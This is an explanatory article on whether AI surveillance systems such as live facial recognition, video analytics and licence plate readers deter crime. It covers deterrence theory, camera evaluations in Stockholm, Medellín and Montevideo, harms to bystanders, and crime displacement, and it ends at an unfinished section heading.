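# Do AI systems deployed for deterrence work, and at what cost to bystanders?

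## What does it mean to use an AI system as a deterrent?

In criminology, deterrence means preventing crime by making people think the risk of being caught or punished is too high. Patrols, burglar alarms, speed cameras and prison sentences all serve partly to deter. Police forces, shops, schools and road authorities now also use AI systems to spot offences or offenders, partly in the hope that the systems' presence will put people off. It is hard to check whether this works, because a crime that someone decided against leaves no victim, report or entry in the statistics.

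Police in Western Australia recently ran a trial of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by in real time with a watchlist (the set of faces for which the system raises an alert). By September 2026 the system had scanned more than 900,000 faces and generated 209 alerts, and police had made 79 arrests, according to RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026). Police Commissioner Col Blanch said in 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026) that deterrence was the primary goal and was "better than trying to catch them on the quiet". In July he had said that other Australian police commissioners were watching the trial closely and were "very interested in rolling that out", as AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* reported.

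Blanch is right only if some people chose not to offend because of the cameras. The number of arrests cannot show this.

### The choice to offend

In the standard account of deterrence, a person chooses to offend if the gain exceeds the perceived probability of capture times the penalty. For example, a thief might value a phone at $200 and be willing to pay $1,000 to avoid the penalty for stealing it. If the thief puts the chance of capture at 10%, the expected penalty is $100 and the theft looks worthwhile. Above 20%, the expected penalty exceeds the value of the phone, and the theft no longer looks worthwhile. A camera that raises the thief's estimate from 15% to 25% therefore prevents the theft, but one that raises it from 10% to 15% does not.

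Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015), in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, gave a fuller version. In slightly simplified notation, a person offends if

G − (p × q × S) − C > K

where G is the gain, p the probability of capture, q the probability that a penalty follows capture, and S the size of that penalty, including informal penalties. C covers other costs, such as shame or a victim who fights back. K is the least profit for which the person will bother, and it is higher for someone with a decent job to go to. Rearranging gives the highest risk of capture that the person will accept:

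p* = (G − C − K) / (q × S)

Suppose the thief treats the risk of a scuffle as a $20 loss, wants a gain of at least $30, and expects half of all arrests to end in a penalty. Then the threshold p* is 150 / 500, or 30%. Longer sentences and worthless loot lower this threshold. Surveillance mostly works instead by raising p for a particular target until it passes the threshold.

Doubling the chance of capture raises the expected penalty by as much as doubling the penalty does, so this arithmetic gives no reason to favour certainty over severity. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of a 1968 economics paper, shows that which one deters more depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Compare a 10% chance of losing $1,000 with a 20% chance of losing $500. The average loss is $100 in both cases, but someone who dislikes risk fears the first more because the possible loss is larger, while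 someone who likes risk fears the second more. In Becker's model, then, a rise in the probability of conviction deters more than an equal percentage rise in the penalty only if offenders, on balance, like risk.

The case for certainty rests more on evidence than on theory. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2017) reviews studies of sudden changes in punishment and policing. In Florida, penalties jump at 18, when young people pass to the adult courts, but researchers found no detectable drop in offending at that age. Much longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. Changes in the number of visible police did affect crime. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which patrols do little to prevent, changed less. A randomised experiment that roughly doubled patrols at high-crime spots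 cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

Nagin concluded that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, which is a narrower claim than the usual one about certain punishment. There is much less evidence that a higher chance of conviction or prison after arrest adds to the effect. One likely reason is that arrest alone brings disgrace among family and friends and can lead to the loss of a job, whatever the court later decides. Another is that would-be offenders know little about the sanctions for specific crimes (National Institute of Justice, *Five Things About Deterrence*, 2016). The effect of speedy punishment is less settled. Tyler (2024) ranks speed second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity, whereas Nagin notes that few researchers have studied it and that even its theoretical effect is ambiguous.

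AI surveillance promises to raise the risk of capture, which seems to be what matters for deterrence, but the strongest evidence for this effect concerns police officers in plain view. An officer raises the risk of capture and can also interrupt a theft before the thief gets the phone. A camera can do that only if somebody is watching and somebody comes. Whether the finding applies to machines is therefore an open question for each type of system.

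The probability in the rule is also the offender's own estimate. According to *Arrested Development*, deterrence policy assumes that people weigh what they think they could gain and lose before offending, and that their beliefs about risk track the actual risk. A system can work perfectly and still fail to deter if the second assumption is false. If a camera raises the true chance of capture to 60%, but a thief who hasn't noticed it still believes the chance is 10%, the thief steals the phone and probably gets arrested. The result is the same if the thief sees the camera but doesn't believe it raises the risk. By the same logic, a warning sign above a dead camera could deter people until they learned that offenders weren't being caught.

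Nagin and colleagues cite studies in which people who had been arrested raised their estimate of the risk, so even a hidden system might eventually deter people through its arrests and the talk about them. However, they consider the evidence for this effect limited. The Western Australian police made their system visible with a marked van, signs and posters at the site, and advance notice on a web page, according to the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. But a person who knows where the van is can go somewhere else, and Nagin and colleagues list predictability among the reasons why a police presence fails to deter. It is seldom clear how much any of this changes what offenders believe. In *Deterrence*, a review for economists, Nagin (2013) listed measuring such perceptions as one of four research priorities.

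### Arrests, and the officers beside the cameras

A system can reduce crime without deterring anyone. If facial recognition leads police to a burglar who breaks into two houses a week, and the burglar spends the next three months in custody, about 26 burglaries do not happen. This is an apprehension effect, meaning that the system prevents crime by leading to arrests that remove active offenders. It may be worth having, but it is different from Blanch's primary goal. It depends on there being active offenders whom the system can find, while deterrence could in principle work on people unknown to the police.

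Nagin and colleagues distinguish two police roles. Police act as "apprehension agents" after a crime and as "sentinels" when their presence stops one. Their model shows that arrests are a poor measure of the sentinel role, because they can fall when deterrence improves. In one example, offenders accept any target with a risk of capture up to 40%. They take 64 of every 1,000 opportunities, and police solve 30% of those crimes. If better-placed patrols make every target in the 30% to 40% range too risky, crime falls by more than half, to 27 of every 1,000 opportunities. But the share of crimes that police solve drops to 22.5%, because the remaining crimes are the hardest to solve, and arrests fall from about 19 to about 6.

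Conversely, a measure can increase arrests without preventing any crime. This happens if it raises the risk of arrest at a target from 10% to 25% when offenders will accept 40%.

Watchlist systems fit this picture loosely, since many of the people they find are wanted for something they did earlier and somewhere else. Their arrests are little evidence of whether anyone decided against a crime near the van. The 79 arrests in Perth show that many wanted people walked past the cameras, perhaps because they missed the signs, doubted the system or did not know that police were looking for them. If recorded crime fell afterwards, the cause could be the arrests rather than deterrence.

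In Western Australia, police staff check every alert and decide whether to approach the person, so each deployment also puts a marked vehicle and several officers on the street. Visible police deter crime even without software. To attribute a drop in crime to the cameras, one would have to compare the deployment with the same van and officers at a similar place with the cameras switched off.

*Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (Piza, 2026) reports that in well-designed field experiments, patrols with licence plate readers consistently deter no more crime than ordinary patrols. This does not settle whether facial recognition adds any deterrence, but it shows that officers can account for all of an effect that a police force might attribute to its equipment.

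### What the systems detect

The main systems differ in what they pick up and in how much of it a would-be offender can see.

- **Cameras with video analysis** record a place while software searches the images for people, vehicles or types of behaviour, either as they happen or later.
- **Facial recognition** runs live, as in Perth, or retrospectively, when police search a stored image of an unknown person against a database after an event.
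- **Licence plate readers** are cameras that read vehicle plates automatically and check them against lists or store them.
- **Gunshot detection** uses microphones and software to classify sounds as gunfire and alert police to the location.
- **Weapon detection** uses scanners at an entrance, or software that examines camera images, to look for guns and knives.

How a system affects a person's choice to offend depends partly on when it detects them. A weapon scanner at a school door can stop a person before the offence if someone acts on the alert. A gunshot detector reacts only after somebody has fired, so it can deter only people who know that the microphones exist and expect police to arrive in time to catch them. Retrospective facial recognition is used later still. It may well help to solve crimes, but it can prevent them only if offenders think of it beforehand.

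### Bystanders

Most people whom these systems observe are bystanders. A bystander here is someone who is neither offending nor sought, but whom a system scans, flags or otherwise affects. The Perth figures give a sense of proportion: roughly 4,300 scans for each alert and more than 11,000 for each arrest. (Scans are not people. Someone who passes the van twice a day may well count twice.)

Bystanders stand to gain if deterrence works, since some of them would otherwise have become victims. They may feel safer, whether or not they are, and use a street or car park they used to avoid. Preventing a crime can also spare offenders' families and taxpayers the burden of arrest and punishment. Nagin and colleagues, adopting a framework by the economist Charles Manski, count three kinds of social cost: the crime itself, the arrest and punishment of offenders, and the enforcement measure. Deterring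 a crime avoids the first two, whereas an arrest prevents at most some future crime and adds to the second.

Losses to bystanders belong under the third heading, and most of them will not appear in a police budget. A false alert, one that points to the wrong person, vehicle, object or event, can lead officers to stop or search somebody who has done nothing wrong. A gunshot alert set off by some other sound can occupy a patrol car that another caller needs. People lose some privacy even when the system deletes their data at once, and some may stay away from a protest, a clinic or a place of worship because of a nearby camera. People who live outside the covered area can also be harmed if crime moves there.

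### Why before-and-after figures mislead

The most common evidence for deterrence is a fall in recorded crime after a system is introduced. In 2026, London's Metropolitan Police reported such a fall in Croydon, in the south of the city, where they had mounted facial recognition cameras on street furniture for six months. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, according to *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Comparing the same months accounts for seasonal differences but not for anything else that changed between the two years, and the announcement gives no figure for a similar place without cameras.

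Suppose a city installs cameras in one area and crime there falls from 1,000 offences to 895. A comparable area without cameras, called a control area, shows what would have happened anyway.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with cameras | 1,000 | 895 | −105 (−10.5%) |
| Control area | 1,000 | 920 | −80 (−8.0%) |

Crime was falling in both areas. Without cameras, offences in the first area would presumably have fallen in line with the second, to 920, so the cameras prevented an estimated 25 offences, which is about 2.7% of 920 and only a quarter of the apparent reduction. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in places with the system to the change in places without it. It assumes that crime in the two areas would have moved in parallel without the cameras. Nobody can observe that directly, but several earlier years of similar movement make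 it more believable. A difference as small as 25 offences could also easily be due to chance.

Authorities seldom choose sites at random, which can also make a deterrent look more effective than it is. Suppose a district averages 900 offences a year, give or take a hundred, and the council buys cameras after a year with 1,000. The next year's total will probably be closer to 900 whatever the council does. This tendency of a place chosen after an unusually bad period to improve without any intervention is called regression to the mean. Comparing the district with a control area corrects for this only if the control area has just had a similarly bad year. If it has had an ordinary year, its crime will stay flat and useless cameras will look effective. The Metropolitan Police selected Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. If crime there had been similarly high for many years, regression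 to the mean would explain little of the fall, but a single pair of figures is not enough to tell whether it had.

Control areas have their own weakness because offenders can move between areas. Displacement occurs when a measure causes crime to shift to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. If 12 of the control area's 920 offences in the table had moved there from the area with cameras, both areas would have had 908 offences without cameras. The cameras would have reduced offences in their own area by 13, but 12 of those would have moved next door. The city would have had only one fewer offence overall, while the difference-in-differences calculation would still give a reduction of 25. Diffusion of benefits is the opposite effect, in which crime also falls outside the area or hours that a measure covers, perhaps because offenders are unsure where the cameras stop. This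 lowers crime in a nearby control area and so makes a system look less effective than it is. Blanch's wish that people with bad intentions would "not go there" in the first place fits either deterrence or displacement, and only counts from the surrounding streets could distinguish the two.

A system that prevents some crime may still raise the recorded total, because cameras can reveal offences that nobody would otherwise have reported. Reporting and recording of crime rose in some areas after cameras were installed, according to the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a research summary from the professional body for police in England and Wales.

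## How much crime do ordinary visible cameras prevent?

Most AI surveillance adds software to cameras, so the baseline for judging it is the effect of cameras alone. If an ordinary camera already prevents 13 thefts in every 100, the software's effect is only what it prevents beyond that. Ordinary cameras, often called closed-circuit television or CCTV, have also been studied for much longer. British authorities began installing them in public places on a large scale in the 1990s, and over about a decade more than three-quarters of the Home Office's spending on crime prevention went to cameras, according to *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (Welsh and Farrington, 2008). Much of the early evidence was poor. Welsh and Farrington rejected 48 of the 92 evaluations they examined, mostly because the evaluators had used no control area.

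### The average effect

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) is the main summary of the evidence and combines 40 years of evaluations. To qualify, an evaluation had to have cameras as its main measure and count crimes before and after in both an area with cameras and a control area. Each area needed at least 20 crimes to begin with. Eighty evaluations qualified. The meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones, covers 76 of them, including 34 from the UK and 24 from the US.

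Each study contributes a relative effect size (RES), which needs only four crime counts:

RES = (a × d) / (b × c)

Here a and b are the crimes before and after in the area with cameras, and c and d are the crimes before and after in the control area. In the earlier example, a city's crime fell from 1,000 offences to 895 with cameras and from 1,000 to 920 without them, so the RES is (1,000 × 920) / (895 × 1,000), or about 1.03. A value above 1 means that the area with cameras did better. The percentage fall is 1 − 1/RES, or 2.7% here, the same as the difference-in-differences estimate. Because the formula compares proportional changes, it also works if one area is much larger than the other.

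The four counts also determine the estimate's precision. If crimes happened independently and at random, the variance of the logarithm of the RES would be 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d. Real crime counts fluctuate more than that, so Welsh and Farrington used a correction that roughly doubles the variance for counts of this size. With the correction, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from a 19% fall to a 16% rise. A single scheme of this size therefore cannot reveal a small effect, so researchers pool results from many schemes.

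Across the 76 evaluations the average RES was 1.14, or a fall in crime of about 13%, with a confidence interval from roughly 7% to 18%. (The same result sometimes appears as a 10% fall, because Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, converted it with a different formula.) The College of Policing gives the results by setting and type of crime:

| | Evaluations | Average change in crime |
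|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | −13% |
| Car parks | 8 | −37% |
| Residential areas | 16 | −12% |
| City and town centres | 33 | Not significant |
| Drug crime | 6 | −20% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | −14% |
| Property crime | 22 | −14% |
| Violent crime | 29 | Not significant |

City and town centres had the most evaluations and the most mixed results. Crime fell significantly in seven schemes there and rose significantly in three.

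For violent crime, the interval runs from a 14% fall to a 5% rise. Cameras may therefore have some effect on violence, but the average effect is probably small, and a city has little evidence to support buying them mainly to prevent assaults.

### How far to trust the average

The schemes differ so much that 13% is a poor forecast for any one of them. Gaffney and colleagues report that about 86% of the variation in results reflects real differences between schemes rather than chance.

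The result for car parks is also hard to attribute to cameras. Welsh and Farrington found that all six car park schemes in their earlier review had added at least one other measure, such as lighting, fencing, fresh paint or guards. In Hartlepool, in north-east England, car thefts fell by 59% in car parks with cameras and by 16% in those without, but the cameras were introduced along with security staff and new payment schemes. The advantage also shrank over time. Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, reports that crime did not fall in a randomised experiment with cameras in commuter car parks. Nobody was using those cameras to direct patrols, so the earlier schemes may have worked because of their operators, their other measures or both.

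The estimated effect also depends on the choice of control area. In Burnley, in northern England, crime fell by 28% in the part of town with cameras, fell by 1% in neighbouring police beats and rose by 10% in the rest of the police division. The cameras therefore appear to have cut crime by about 27% compared with the neighbouring beats, or about 35% compared with the rest of the division. Welsh and Farrington considered the neighbouring beats more similar to the town centre, but cameras are also most likely to have side effects in neighbouring areas.

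In Cambridge, recorded crime fell by 14% in an area with cameras and by 27% in a shopling area without them. If this comparison is taken at face value, the cameras raised crime by about 18%. But in surveys, the share of people who had been victims rose by three percentage points in both areas, so the cameras may have changed only how many offences people reported and police recorded. However, the areas were not very alike to begin with, since 26% of people interviewed in the area with cameras had been victims in the previous year, compared with 11% in the other.

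Publication bias could inflate the average if evaluators tend not to publish failures. Piza and colleagues tested for this, and 55% of the papers they included came from outside the usual academic publications, according to the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention*. Including those papers should reduce publication bias, though a report by an agency that runs cameras may be biased in other ways. Assessors disagree about the review's overall quality. The College of Policing judged it systematic enough to rule out most forms of bias, whereas Gaffney and colleagues rated it "low" on a standard checklist. They noted that it had no table describing the individual studies and, apart from the test for publication bias, no assessment of how biased each study might be.

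The bias can also make cameras look useless or harmful. If a council installs them because a new gang is active and the gang stays, crime may keep rising despite the cameras. Alexandrie tried to avoid both errors by reviewing only studies in which chance, or something close to it, decided where the cameras went, and only seven qualified. Those that measured total crime in public streets and city-centre subway stations found falls of 24% to 28%. A later Swedish summary, SNS's *What is the effect of police interventions and surveillance cameras on crime* (2024), gives 20% to 25% for urban areas. The better-designed studies have thus produced larger estimates for city streets than the meta-analysis did, but there are few of them and they mostly concern newer equipment.

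### Stockholm, Medellín and Montevideo

Three of the better studies used places still waiting for cameras as control areas. In each study, a city had decided to put cameras in many places, but permits and wiring determined which places got them first.

Stockholm's transit authority installed cameras throughout its 100 subway stations between late 2006 and 2008, with signs at the entrances and on the platforms. It started with underground stations that had only one exit, then proceeded in no particular order. Priks (2015), in *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, analysed daily crime reports from 97 of the stations and found no effect across the network as a whole. But at the 17 stations in the city centre, crime fell by about 25%, or some 34 offences per station per year.

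Pickpocketing at these stations fell by 23%, while drug offences and assaults did not clearly change. Robbery fell by around 60%, but that estimate is based on only 271 incidents, and the effect disappears in some versions of the analysis. The pattern makes sense if professional pickpockets look out for cameras and people in drunken fights do not. Priks suggests that city stations attracted more organised thieves or had guards closer, but he could not tell which mattered.

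Priks had no arrest figures. He argues that the cameras deterred crime because it fell as soon as they were installed, and because pickpockets often received only fines, which would not have taken them off the platforms. To check whether crime had already been falling, he tested for an effect at false installation dates up to 18 months earlier and found none. After allowing for some theft that moved just outside the stations, he put the cost at about $2,000 per crime prevented. This calculation assigns no monetary value to passengers' loss of privacy.

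In early 2013, officials in Medellín, Colombia, chose 587 crime hotspots for new cameras without ranking them. By April 2015, contractors had installed 448 cameras, in an order that depended on permits, power and internet connections. In *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020) divided the city into squares 70 metres wide and counted the crimes in each square every month. Crime fell by 19% in squares within 120 metres of a new camera, about as far as an operator could see clearly, and by 26% in squares within 60 metres.

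Unlike in Stockholm, violence fell too. Homicides and assaults together dropped by 26%, compared with 17% for property crime.

Arrests showed no clear change across the covered squares. They fell by 11% in squares within 60 metres of a camera but rose by about 5% a little further out. The city kept 12 operators on each shift as it added cameras, so the number of cameras per operator rose from 32 to 69. An operator watching one camera at a time could have given each about 45 minutes a day before the expansion and 21 minutes after it. Gómez and colleagues conclude that the cameras mostly deterred people rather than helping police to catch them.

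This is probably the best evidence that ordinary cameras deter crime, but Medellín was also introducing GPS tracking of patrols and new police coordination centres at the time. The researchers compared squares within the same district and month, which removes the influence of any change that affected a whole district equally. It would not remove the influence of patrols that paid more attention to the streets with new cameras.

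The same problem is more serious in Montevideo, Uruguay, where police began installing cameras in five areas in 2013 and started continuous patrols there at the same time. A monitoring centre with more than a hundred staff watched the cameras and could send a patrol in about five minutes. *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime* (Munyo and Rossi, 2018) compared streets that already had cameras with streets that would get them later. Crime fell by about 19%, starting in the first month after installation.

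Thefts and robberies accounted for the fall, while assaults and domestic violence, which more often happen indoors, did not change. This makes it less likely that crime was falling everywhere, but it does not separate the effect of the cameras from that of the patrols, since officers on the street can't see into homes either. Munyo and Rossi say their estimate covers both. They favour deterrence as the explanation, but could not test it without arrest figures. By early 2016, prosecutors had used the cameras' footage in 288 cases, so some of the fall may have come from catching offenders.

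### Monitoring, patrols and lighting

In the 2019 meta-analysis, actively monitored camera schemes, in which an operator watches the live pictures and can call for help, cut crime by about 15% on average. Passive schemes, which only record for later use, had no significant effect, with an interval from a 7% fall to a 5% rise.

This fits the idea that a camera raises the risk of capture only if somebody comes in response. However, nobody assigned schemes to active or passive monitoring at random, and the comparison is confounded by country. According to Gaffney and colleagues, every British scheme in the review whose type of monitoring was known used active monitoring. British schemes also did best, with an average fall in crime of about 21%, while the Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports no significant effect in the United States. Some of the apparent benefit of active monitoring may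 therefore come from something else about British schemes.

The Medellín results also complicate the case for active monitoring, because crime fell there while the number of cameras per operator doubled. According to Alexandrie, property crime in San Francisco fell around cameras that nobody watched live. Offenders may have assumed someone was watching. If so, those in Medellín did not soon learn otherwise, since the effect there grew during the study.

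Crime also fell more when cameras were combined with several other measures, such as lighting, fencing and police patrols. These schemes cut crime by about 34%. Cameras alone cut it by about 8%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and cameras with one other measure did no better than cameras alone. The 34% is the effect of all the measures together, and a car park with new lamps and a guard would probably have become safer even without cameras.

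In a randomised trial in Newark, New Jersey, Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2015) tested more active camera monitoring combined with directed patrols in places that already had cameras. Gómez and colleagues report that violent crime and disorder fell significantly there. Since the cameras were already in place, the improvement came from the added monitoring and patrols.

More recent studies suggest the same. In a September 2026 update, Piza counted 12 controlled evaluations published since the meta-analysis. Six found significant reductions in crime, and four of those six had paired cameras with measures such as directed patrols or better lighting and signs. Counting significant results is crude, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. But if cameras never worked, six significant reductions out of 12 would be very unlikely unless many failures had gone unpublished. Two of the 12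 evaluations paired cameras only with another surveillance technology, either licence plate readers or gunshot detection, and neither found a significant reduction.

### Could software do the watching?

Companies and police forces could use AI to watch the footage that operators don't have time to watch. Software can examine every picture from every camera at once and alert a person when it detects a fight, a weapon or someone climbing a fence. In Medellín, where there are 69 cameras per operator, that would be a large increase from the 21 minutes of viewing each camera gets a day.

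How much this helps depends first on the number of false alerts. Medellín had 831 working cameras by 2015, or about 69 per operator. If each camera produced one false alert a day, an operator would have to check about three an hour. At one per camera per hour, the operator would have to check more than one a minute and would soon start ignoring them.

The second constraint is what happens after an operator sees a crime. Piza reports that in an earlier study of Newark's cameras, police took enforcement action at the scene in 33% of the cases operators spotted in progress, compared with 17% of the cases that came from emergency calls. For violent crimes there was no significant difference. Police still took no action at the scene in two-thirds of the cases operators spotted, and better detection could have changed those cases only if it had come sooner. Software also would not remove the delay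 in some English control rooms where, according to Gaffney and colleagues, staff who saw a crime had no direct line to the police and had to ring the public emergency number, where their calls got no priority.

Offenders are also unlikely to notice the upgrade, because a camera with video analysis usually looks the same from the street as one without it. In the short run, any extra deterrence would have to come from publicity or word of arrests.

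The closest thing to a test comes from real-time crime centres, where analysts combine camera images with plate readers, gunshot detectors and predictive software to direct patrols and investigations. About 300 American police agencies had one by 2025. Piza cites research in which the opening of such centres in Chicago's police districts coincided with reductions of roughly 3% to 17% across ten categories of serious crime. A separate Chicago study found that cameras and gunshot sensors alone did not help police solve more shootings, but that non-fatal shootings were 19% to 24% more likely to be solved in districts with a working centre.

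These results are encouraging, but crime centres add analysts and new working methods as well as software, and Piza notes that the evidence comes from a handful of cities. None of these studies switched video analysis on at some cameras and off at others, so they cannot show whether the AI prevented any crime. A trial like the one in Newark could test this by randomly assigning a city's existing cameras to receive software alerts, extra human operators or neither, with the same number of patrol officers ready to respond to each group.

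## Does surveillance move crime elsewhere?

The 25% fall in crime at Stockholm's central subway stations overstates the benefit to the city if pickpockets moved to the streets above, and understates it if thieves in those streets were deterred too. Researchers cannot tell which happened from crime counts inside the stations alone. Even a map of crime across the whole city can miss some displacement, because an offender may change the time, method or type of crime instead of the place.

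### Forms of displacement

Criminologists usually distinguish six forms of displacement. Guerette and Bowers collected 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evaluators had run 572 tests for displacement and diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, part of a guide for police, gives the results for five of the six forms.

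| What changes | Example | Tests | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A pickpocket moves from the platform to the bus stop outside | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | A burglar starts robbing people in the street | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | A burglar switches from homes to businesses | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | A burglar who used the back alley comes in at the front | 49 | 22% | 12% |
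| Time | A robber waits until the patrol has left | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | – | – | – |

Displacement in time turned up most often, in 36% of the tests for it, but that figure is rough because it rests on 11 positive results out of 31. Only 5% of all tests looked for this form, while almost half looked for movement to another place. Evaluators may also test for a shift in time mainly when they already suspect one. Across all forms, evaluators found displacement in 26% of tests and diffusion in 27%. In 13 of the evaluations, the data allowed a comparison of how much crime moved to other places with how much was prevented, and on average the amount that moved was smaller.

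A change of offender matters most for the apprehension effect. Jailing a burglar prevents burglaries as long as nobody takes the burglar's place, but jailing a street dealer may prevent no drug sales if another dealer serves the customers who come to the same corner.

### Which offences move most easily?

Whether an offender moves depends on the same calculation as the original choice to offend. The thief in the earlier example values a phone at $200 and would pay $1,000 to avoid the penalty. If a camera raises the risk of capture on one street to 25%, each theft there brings an expected loss of $50. On another street the risk is 15%, so each theft would still bring an expected profit of $50. If getting to know that street takes time and trouble that the thief values at $60, a casual thief who would steal only one phone gives up, but a professional who would steal five moves.

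The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists motivation, familiarity and opportunity as the main influences on whether crime moves. People who steal for a living or to pay for drugs are more likely to look for another target than people who act on impulse or in anger. Offenders tend to choose places they already know from home, work or their usual routes, so displaced crime should mostly appear nearby. Some offences hardly move. Few commuters, for example, would switch to a less convenient road just to speed. After street closures and intensive policing at a prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved to other areas, and many had given up the trade.

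The same calculation can produce diffusion of benefits, if offenders decide that the remaining opportunities nearby are no longer worth the effort.

### The weighted displacement quotient

To measure movement between places, an evaluator needs crime counts from the target area, from a surrounding buffer where displaced crime would probably go, and from a control area that the measure does not affect. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, combined these counts in the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ):

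WDQ = (B₂/C₂ − B₁/C₁) / (T₂/C₂ − T₁/C₁)

T, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after the measure. Dividing by the control area's count removes changes that affected all three areas by the same proportion. The numerator is then the change in the buffer area, and the denominator is the change in the target area.

Suppose crime in the target area falls from 200 to 150, crime in the buffer rises from 300 to 320, and crime in the control area stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the WDQ is −0.4. The buffer gained 20 crimes while the target area lost 50, so 40% of the reduction appears to have moved to the buffer.

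A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the benefit, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. A quotient below −1 means that displacement outweighed the benefit. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of the benefit to the buffer, and if it is above +1, the buffer improved more than the target area did.

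These readings make sense only if the measure reduced crime in the target area in the first place. If crime there had risen from 200 to 210 in the example, the quotient would be +2, which looks like strong diffusion even though crime rose in both areas. A tiny fall in the target area causes a different problem, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce an enormous quotient. It is therefore safer to report the total net effect as well, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* defines as:

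TNE = (T₁ × C₂/C₁ − T₂) + (B₁ × C₂/C₁ − B₂)

In the original example this is 50 − 20, or 30 crimes prevented overall.

### What camera studies found

Fifty of the studies in the 2019 meta-analysis of cameras tested for displacement or diffusion. Six found displacement and 15 found diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Systematic Reviews of Video Surveillance in Public Places*, so at least 29 found neither. This suggests that cameras don't always displace crime, but the tally doesn't show how much crime moved or how small a shift each study could have detected.

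Priks estimated that cameras at 17 Stockholm stations deterred 575 crimes a year and that 75 of these moved outside. He put the displaced share at about 15%. To separate crimes inside the stations from those just outside, he searched police reports for words such as "parking lot" and "bus stop". At the central stations, crime just outside rose by about 130% after the cameras were installed, but this was only about four extra crimes per station per year, compared with 34 fewer inside.

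Pickpocketing outside the stations roughly quadrupled, while assaults and drug offences, which the cameras had not reduced inside, did not change outside either. This pattern fits displacement, since an unrelated rise in crime around the stations might have included those offences too. However, the analysis covers only 1,003 incidents outside stations, and the rise in total crime is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Priks also had no data on pickpockets who moved to department stores or another city.

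Other camera studies found less movement. Gómez and colleagues found no evidence of displacement or diffusion in Medellín, and Munyo and Rossi found no significant displacement in Montevideo. *Measuring Potential Diffusion of Benefits and Crime Displacement Near Public Surveillance Systems* (2011), an Urban Institute evaluation of cameras in Baltimore, Chicago and Washington, detected no displacement to nearby areas. Maps of crime suggested some diffusion, but it disappeared in more rigorous analyses.

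In Stockholm, Medellín and Montevideo, the control areas were places due to get cameras later, so any thieves who moved there would have made the cameras look more effective than they were.

### Larger experiments with police

Police experiments can show what happens when a city raises the risk of capture in many places at once. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) summarises one in Bogotá, Colombia. Blattman and colleagues assigned 1,919 street segments to receive more police, more city services such as street-light repairs, both, or neither for eight months. Patrolling increased by 84% on streets assigned more police, but the direct effect on crime there was negligible. Blattman and colleagues estimated that about 872 crimes moved to streets within 250 metres, and property crime in particular appeared to spill over.

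A lot of crime could move elsewhere even though it hardly fell on the treated streets, because each treated street has many neighbours and a small rise on each of them adds up to a large total. Adding up these small rises also magnifies any errors in them, so the figure of 872 is much less certain than it looks. The experiment does show that a city can miss a large part of a measure's effect if it counts crime only on the treated streets.

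Carvalho and Guerra studied 3,423 roadblocks that police set up in 2012 and 2013 in Fortaleza, a city of about 2.5 million people in north-east Brazil. A typical roadblock had five or six officers, lasted about five and a half hours and stopped nearly 100 vehicles. The researchers divided the city into 2,562 hexagons and counted the robberies and murders in each for every six-hour period. They estimated that an average roadblock cut violent crime in its hexagon by 35%, and they found no evidence that crime moved to areas within 1.5 kilometres or that the reduction spread to them.

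The researchers also tested whether roadblocks shifted crime to a later time, which few studies do. Taken together, the 16 time periods they examined showed no significant effect. The most notable results were that, for each hour of a roadblock, violent crime in the hexagon was about 6.6% higher over the following six hours, then lower about two and three days later. The initial rise could mean that some robbers waited for the police to leave, but chance could also explain the pattern.

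Carvalho and Guerra suggest that the roadblocks displaced little crime because drivers could not predict where the next one would be. In Bogotá, the extra police kept returning to the same streets for months, which gave offenders time to learn which streets to avoid. The type of crime is unlikely to explain the difference, since about 95% of the violent crimes in Fortaleza were robberies, which should move fairly easily. Carvalho and Guerra also note that extra foot patrols in Newark reduced violence overall, but some robbery moved to other places and times.

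If predictability matters this much, fixed cameras should displace more crime than mobile ones. A facial recognition van could be as unpredictable as a Fortaleza roadblock, but not if police announce its deployments in advance, as they do in Western Australia.

### Why a test can find no displacement

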